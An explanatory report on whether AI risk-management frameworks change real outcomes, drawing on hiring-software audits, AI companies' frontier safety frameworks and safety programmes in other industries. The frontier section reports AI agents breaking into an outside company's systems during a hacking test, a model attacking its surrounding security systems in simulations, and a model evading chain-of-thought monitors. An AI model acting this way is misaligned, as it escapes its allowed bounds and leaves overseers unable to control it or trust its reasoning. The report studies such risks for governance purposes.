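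So Local Law 144 has not been a fair test of mandatory audits. Employers might have posted more reports, and perhaps bought better tools, if they had expected inspections. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would at least let officials see the software as well as the report.

Advice from the law firm DLA Piper shows how employers may respond to stricter enforcement. The firm recommends that they list their tools, obtain a valid audit, check their notices and keep organised records. These steps are sensible for a client worried about fines, but none of them involves replacing a tool that treats applicants unequally, which the law doesn't require either.

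Governments can also offer records as proof of progress. City & State (2026) reported in August that a state audit of New York City's use of AI had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report "featured a record number of algorithmic tools documented". An agency needs to know which tools it uses in order to manage them, but a longer list doesn't show that any of them improved.

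### What executives report

Surveys cover far more companies, but they depend on what people choose to say. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 large companies in early 2024. The researchers were from Stanford University and the consulting company Accenture, and all the respondents were top executives who knew about their company's policies on responsible AI.

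Each company received two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered areas such as risk processes, leadership and training. The operational score was the share of relevant safeguards, such as bias mitigation or adversarial testing, that the executive said were fully in place. Nine per cent of companies reached the top level on the organisational scale and only 0.8% did on the operational scale, but none reached it on both. On the operational scale, 7% of companies scored zero.

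Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution. That is plausible, and the theory of decoupling would predict it, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. A company receives partial credit for a half-developed process but none for a half-introduced safeguard, so a company halfway through everything would score about 50 for organisation and 0 for operations.

A company can also get a lower operational score for looking for risks, because the score includes only safeguards against the risks that the executive considers relevant. A company that names one risk and has all four listed safeguards against it scores 100. Another that names three risks and has six of the twelve listed safeguards scores 50, although it has more safeguards. The survey found that companies naming more risks tended to have lower operational scores. The researchers suggest that extra risks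 complicate the work, but the scoring could produce a similar pattern.

Executives may also be wrong about their own companies, or truthfully report a process that has never reached the developers, as at the start-up with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Reuel and colleagues kept the responses anonymous to encourage honesty, but acknowledge that people tend to give answers that make them look good.

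The operational score therefore describes changes at the third step of the ladder, but the only evidence for them is what an executive says. Even accurate answers could not show that a framework caused the safeguards, because careful companies may be more likely both to adopt a framework and to build safer systems. The two would then be correlated even if the framework had no effect.

### Public tests of face analysis

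The most convincing example of measured improvement began outside the companies that made the systems. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies and showed that the programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini then tested the programs again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Within seven months of the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had all released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women that were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. This is evidence at the third step of the ladder, because researchers outside the companies measured both the old and new software.

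Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. The two programs performed significantly worse overall than those of the three named companies, which suggests that industry-wide progress does not fully explain the named companies' improvement.

The comparison is not conclusive. The first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. Five companies are too few to rule out other differences between them, such as how much each had already planned to spend on a new version. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed and could focus on improving their results on it. A lower error rate also does not establish that harm fell, since a more accurate program might be more useful for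 surveillance.

Outside pressure explains these updates much better than a framework does. The first audit came five years before NIST published the AI RMF, and the companies faced embarrassing results that journalists and customers could easily understand. Their engineers may have followed some internal process in making the repairs, but there is no evidence that a risk management framework prompted the work.

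New York's law also requires companies to publish results, so publicity alone doesn't explain the difference. The face analysis researchers chose the test, gave it to every company and published the results side by side. In New York, each employer hires its own auditor, the data vary, and the report may be several clicks deep in the employer's website. Job seekers can't use these reports to compare employers, and software companies have little reason to fear coming last.

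### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether a framework improves AI systems, researchers would need to measure companies' systems before and after the companies adopt it, compare them with systems from similar companies that don't, and use a test that the companies did not design. Lane recommends the baseline measurement and the comparison group for studies of AI standards, and suggests starting with a feasibility study.

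Suppose 60 companies that sell hiring software agree to take part. The researchers first run every product on the same hidden set of applications. They then randomly assign the companies to four groups of 15 to separate the effect of the framework from that of public pressure.

| | Results stay private | Researchers publish results by name |
|---|---|---|
| No new framework | Comparison group | Public pressure only |
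| Company adopts the framework | Framework only | Both |

A year later, the researchers run the test again. Suppose that among companies with the framework only, the average difference in wrongful rejections between two groups of applicants has fallen from 10 percentage points to 6. In the comparison group, it has fallen from 10 to 7, perhaps because all the companies bought better models from the same supplier. The estimated effect of the framework is then:

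(10 − 6) − (10 − 7) = 1 percentage point

Without the comparison group, the framework would have received credit for all four points.

An effect that small would be difficult to detect. If the improvement typically varied by about 4 points between companies, a trial with 30 companies using the framework and 30 without it could reliably detect only an effect of roughly 3 points or more. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 250 companies in each group, which may be more than the market contains.

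The researchers should also collect evidence at the other steps of the ladder, such as dated risk registers and release plans. To estimate harm, they could ask experienced recruiters to read a random sample of real applications without knowing which ones the software had rejected. If the framework had no effect, evidence from these steps would help show where the process had failed. The remedy would depend on whether engineers never heard about a recorded fault or tried to fix it and couldn't.

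Several things could spoil the results. Companies in the comparison group might copy the framework or hire people who had used it elsewhere. Companies that volunteer may already be unusually careful. AI products also change quickly, which makes it hard to hold everything else constant. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers face similar problems, such as pupils who change classes during a trial, and still run useful experiments. At a National Academies workshop, Daniel Ho of Stanford suggested that slower product launches would create more opportunities for randomised tests, because researchers could compare people who received a system early with those still waiting for it.

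Randomised trials can be very expensive. A cheaper option would be to test hiring software sold in the EU before and after the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, and compare it with similar products sold only elsewhere. This would be less reliable than random assignment, because companies may prepare early, and other laws or customers' demands may change at the same time. It would also measure the combined effect of the high-risk duties, not the effect of Article 9 alone. But researchers would only have to persuade companies to let them test their software, not to adopt a framework. They would need to take the first measurements soon, before providers finish changing their products to comply.

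## Do the safety frameworks of leading AI companies change what they release?

Safety frameworks have changed at least two major releases. In May 2025, Anthropic added new protections against chemical and biological weapons to a model before selling it. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some internal work on a model that was unusually good at hacking. It released the model in September with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. Each company's framework called for such steps, although OpenAI had also just had a serious accident. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and have more than once relaxed a commitment shortly before it would have bound them.

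### From threshold to decision

A frontier safety framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes a capability that would make a model dangerous. The company runs evaluations to find out how close a model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the framework calls for safeguards, and someone decides whether they are good enough for the model to go ahead.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out this sequence in detail. For each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, the company sets an earlier alert threshold to give staff time to respond. If a model triggers an alert, the company prepares a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level, staff may just move the alert threshold. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence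 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer lists specific safeguards for future thresholds. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

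| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

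No outsider has a general veto at any of the three companies. Anthropic comes closest to giving one. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on its models adding little to risks that other companies already create.

Some thresholds are very hard to define. One of Anthropic's applies when AI doubles the rate of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods triple what each unit of it achieves, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one:

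(3 × 3) × (3 × 3) = 81-fold

Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. To apply this rule, Anthropic would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which gives it a lot of discretion to reach the answer it prefers.

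### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards.

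On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, as it had been able to do for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. Applying the safeguards by default in uncertain cases matters a great deal, because tests of dangerous capabilities seldom give a clear answer.

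The main change to the product was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with such weapons. Anthropic can exempt trusted users. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers. In tests that Anthropic reported in early 2025, a version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but required about 24% more computation. This is evidence at the third step of the ladder, a change in the system, though it cannot establish whether the classifiers have prevented an attack.

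The framework probably explains much of the change. Anthropic's (2026) policy update page includes an October 2024 plan that already described access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Engineers were therefore preparing for a written requirement seven months before a model triggered it. Anthropic also released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4 but without ASL-3 safeguards. The company's reputation was at stake with both models, so general caution does not fully explain why only Opus 4 got the safeguards. Still, a careful company with no written framework might also have reserved its most expensive protections for its strongest model.

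### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this rating for its next model, Astra. It had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High.

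OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. OpenAI's experts told Astra to attack a widely used browser without suggesting how. Astra broke into one version in 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take over a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

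OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to argue that Astra fell short of "many" well-protected systems. It chose the more cautious reading, which meant requirements applied to the model's development as well as its release.

OpenAI was already under pressure because, earlier that summer, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's accounts make it possible to roughly separate what it did because of the accident from what it did because of the framework.

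| Change | Main reason |
|---|---|
| A two-week pause in some training of the newest models | The accident |
| Monitoring of training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use software tools | The accident |
| Monitoring of all Astra's internal work with tools | The possible Critical rating |
| A pause in Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | The possible Critical rating |
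| Access to advanced hacking features for only a small group of testers | The Critical rating |
| Monitoring of customers' tasks in which Astra uses tools | Both |

The division is not exact, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to both developments together. OpenAI also says it needs a broader approach than its current framework, which suggests that the framework alone would not have produced all these changes. Before the accident, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and testing in which its models used tools.

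These safeguards require extra computing and limit what customers can do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warns that the checks may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. At launch, Astra could review code for security problems but would not create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

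The model itself also behaved differently in tests. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts involving hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the accident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later cautioned that having no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, are an important safeguard, but they may work less well on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

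OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical finding and 27 days after announcing that it could not rule one out. The framework helped delay and change the release, but OpenAI alone judged that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical too, but this is weaker evidence of the framework's influence because the company had already built the main safeguards.

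### Commitments that changed as they came due

Anthropic revised two commitments shortly before the ASL-3 release. One was a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic dropped this promise as unnecessarily complex on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it would have applied to Opus 4.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft by one of a few employees. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's argument may be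 sound, but it would have applied equally six months earlier, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or found that it could not meet the standard.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework. Under the first version, it could not release a model rated above medium in any category, and some of its models had already reached medium for persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it planned to rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, pointing out that the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural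 interests.

The same update allows OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Another critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized the new text for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. But it welcomed the attention to internal use of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI applied safeguards of this kind to Astra 16 months later.

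The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

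The new policy still promises to delay a highly capable model, but only in two cases. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained the risk and that its own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise applies if one close competitor is reckless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

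This change also came as Anthropic's models approached a threshold. Two weeks earlier, the company had determined that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published the report on sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required, so it did not use the uncertainty to avoid that work. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, praised the new Risk Reports but warned in *Time* magazine that without firm thresholds, danger could build gradually, with no single moment when people would raise the alarm.

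All three companies' frameworks now let them consider what their competitors are doing. Google DeepMind, for example, may treat the extra risk from a release as low if similar models with few safeguards are already public. Suppose attackers can already use two poorly guarded models, and the chance of a catastrophe this year is 10%. A third might raise it to 11%. Its developer can truthfully report adding only one percentage point, but if the other two developers reason the same way, none of them reduces the original 10% risk. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

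Some revisions strengthened oversight. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and since July the company has had to disclose when it removes material from the public version. But the July update also requires Anthropic to show the full report to only 200 or more employees, where it previously had to show it to all staff with regular clearance. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. OpenAI is also revising its framework, but it is not clear who will apply the new version, because the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

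### How outsiders grade the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most systematic scoring in December 2025. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic at the top. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

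For the winter 2025 index of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, a panel of experts graded eight companies. The panel used 35 indicators, which included published safety tests and whistleblower protections as well as frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C.

Both exercises depend on judgements about what a good company should do, and SaferAI's assesses only the text. Less than three months after Anthropic's framework received the top score, the company removed its main commitment to pause. OpenAI's framework, which had scored about a third in an earlier SaferAI rating, later helped change a major release. A framework's score is therefore a poor guide to whether the company will follow it. The score is more useful for finding gaps, such as a failure to specify how much risk is too much.

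Other reviews discuss the policies without scoring them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the policies of twelve developers have in common. A 2026 review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the latest version better than the previous one, but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

Checking what a company does requires access to it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. The assessors could find out whether a safeguard works as described, which nobody can learn by scoring a framework, but they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

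### When the law requires a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, assesses its models and applies safeguards, but the company chooses the thresholds. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can still lawfully weaken a commitment, but it is harder to do so quietly. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the news site TensorFeed.

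New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Serious incidents must be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

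Companies commit to more when they sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code. They agree to define measurable levels of risk, state which levels they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is acceptable, though each company still chooses what counts as acceptable. They also send the AI Office a report on each model before launch. METR (2025) turned the chapter into a template, which includes sections on how a company decides whether to accept a risk and when it expects to reach higher levels of risk.

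The code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the Act, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

No regulator appears to have fined a developer for breaking its framework yet. The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The complaint was possible because OpenAI had written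 a requirement specific enough that it could be accused of breaking it. Like the deception claims over unkept safety promises, the complaint gives company lawyers a reason to prefer looser wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also responded by writing compliance documents separate from their main safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Keeping the documents separate lets a company set ambitious goals without making each one a legal duty, but its boldest promises may then be the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

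The law seems to have widened what OpenAI covers. Harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks in the EU code, so a company that wants to follow the code has to cover it. OpenAI includes it in its document for regulators, although it dropped the closely related persuasion category in 2025.

There is less sign that the law has made companies firmer about when they would stop. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it describes the safety goals in its new public roadmap as "not hard commitments". It attributes the change to competition, not legal risk, and it had been loosening parts of its policy since 2024, before any of these laws applied, so the timing does not show that SB 53 caused the change. But SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework, not for writing a weak one, which gives a company worried about penalties a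 reason to promise less. The EU code limits how little a signatory can promise by requiring each one to include some rule for holding back a model.

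## What happened when similar frameworks were measured in other industries?

Factories, hospitals and air forces have used management standards, checklists and written safety arguments for decades, and researchers have measured the pollution, injuries and deaths that followed. The results vary widely. Deaths nearly halved in eight hospitals after surgical teams began using a 19-item checklist, but barely changed when all hospitals in Ontario, Canada, adopted checklists. In one large study, factories with an environmental certificate cut their pollution more than others did, while chemical companies that joined an industry pledge improved no faster than those that didn't. The programmes with better results usually had someone from outside checking the work.

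### Management standards for pollution and quality

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, also lets each organisation set its own targets and hire an outside auditor to certify it, but it does not limit how much a factory may pollute.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, tested whether a standard with such weak monitoring and sanctions could still reduce pollution. Among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources under the Clean Air Act, they found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Their companion study of about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations.

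Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, which makes these results hard to interpret. A factory that has already ordered cleaner equipment may apply because it expects to do well. Potoski and Prakash tried to account for this statistically, but other researchers have reached different results. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance, and suggests that some heavy polluters may seek the certificate to reduce public pressure and government inspections. The facilities in Potoski and Prakash's study also had to obey the Clean Air Act, so the results concern what a voluntary standard adds to binding law and do not show that it could replace that law.

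A management standard can also help a company without doing much for the people the company might harm. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This is unsurprising, because ISO 9001 covers product and service quality, not workers' safety. Similarly, an AI certificate might win the hiring company new customers without reducing wrongful rejections, unless the company had made that one of its objectives.

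### The chemical industry's pledge

The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after several accidents had damaged its reputation, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the main American trade association had to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

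King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions, but a simple total would treat all chemicals alike. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of its size and type:

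relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

Members of Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than average for their type of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that joining did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down. The study covers only toxic emissions, so members may have made more progress in other areas, such as preparing for emergencies.

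The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during these years, so a member could have reported a large reduction and credited the programme. Only a comparison with non-members would have revealed the mistake.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked partly as insurance. After an accident, a member could cite its participation to argue that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. Membership also made careful and careless companies look alike, so outsiders found it harder to pressure the worst ones. A framework can therefore make a company easier to defend while reducing the pressure on it to improve.

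### One surgical checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and check that the patient has received antibiotics in time.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. Its striking results led thousands of hospitals to adopt the checklist. Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals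 introduced checklists.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Evidence that staff followed it | Staff completed all six measured safety steps for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 |

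One explanation, suggested by the last row, is that some Ontario staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. In the successful study, staff missed at least one of the six steps for 43% of patients, yet Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use. The two figures measure different things, since a team can use a checklist and still miss a step. But Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted the Ontario figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

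Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Patients' odds of dying fell only in those operations. Staff may be more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, so this result may be weaker evidence than it seems that the checklist works when used properly. Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients explain much of the worse result where staff did not complete the checklist.

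The eight hospitals also did much more than introduce a checklist. Each had a local leader and a full-time data collector, and researchers told each leader where the hospital was falling short before staff began using the checklist. Staff adapted it to their own routines. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Across all eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special programme or education.

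Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. About 60% of the operations were on patients who did not stay overnight, and the death rate was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals achieved with the checklist. In the four richer hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' study, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But their complication rate fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, so a hospital's wealth does not fully explain the difference.

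The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the results, but the staff knew about the study either way. A 2015 randomised trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in two Norwegian hospitals supports a real effect. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

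It would also be wrong to conclude that the Ontario checklist did nothing. The fall from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations:

(0.0071 − 0.0065) × 106,370 ≈ 64

The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. They rule out the halving of deaths seen in the first study, but a smaller benefit would still be valuable for something so cheap. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results elsewhere.

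So the checklist can probably save lives, but requiring hospitals to use it does not reliably produce the improvement that a motivated hospital can achieve. Ontario published the share of operations in which staff used the checklist, and hospitals could reach 100% on that measure without making surgery safer.

### Security and safety on paper

Computer security is closer to AI than surgery is. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Corey Angst and colleagues combined records on more than 5,000 American hospitals with records of 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They used a statistical model to estimate which hospitals had adopted security measures symbolically and which had adopted them substantively.

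Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology was less effective at the symbolic adopters. Hospitals that built security into their daily routines had fewer breaches, although the benefits took time to appear. Angst and colleagues inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size, age and ownership, rather than by observing staff. A small hospital might have more breaches simply because it cannot afford specialists. Hospitals with poor security may also miss some breaches, which would make them look safer than they are.

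Safety cases, which Google DeepMind requires for models that reach a critical capability level, are meant to prevent this kind of symbolic adoption. The organisation must argue from evidence for a claim about safety. For the hiring software, the claim might be that the hospital's applicants with employment gaps face at most a two-point higher risk of wrongful rejection. The evidence would be a test, and the organisation would have to explain why the people in the test resemble the hospital's applicants. If most of them were office workers and the hospital mainly hires nurses, the argument would be weak even if the test was accurate. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

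On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

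The people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a documentation exercise. BAE Systems presented the work as complete with more than 40% of the hazards still open and more than 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted this, and QinetiQ, an independent adviser, signed off the work without checking it properly.

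Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people would look for dangers rather than proof of safety. He also wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written within the organisation that used the aircraft. One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, and the important hazard is easier to recognise after a crash. But the review documents in detail how an organisation can complete a long safety analysis and miss a fatal fault the analysis was supposed to find.

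### Random workplace inspections

Inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint. This makes their effect hard to measure, because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if nobody visits. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected.

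Levine (2012) testified to Congress that injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted for at least five years. There was no detectable effect on employment, pay or sales, but the estimate for sales was imprecise, ranging from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

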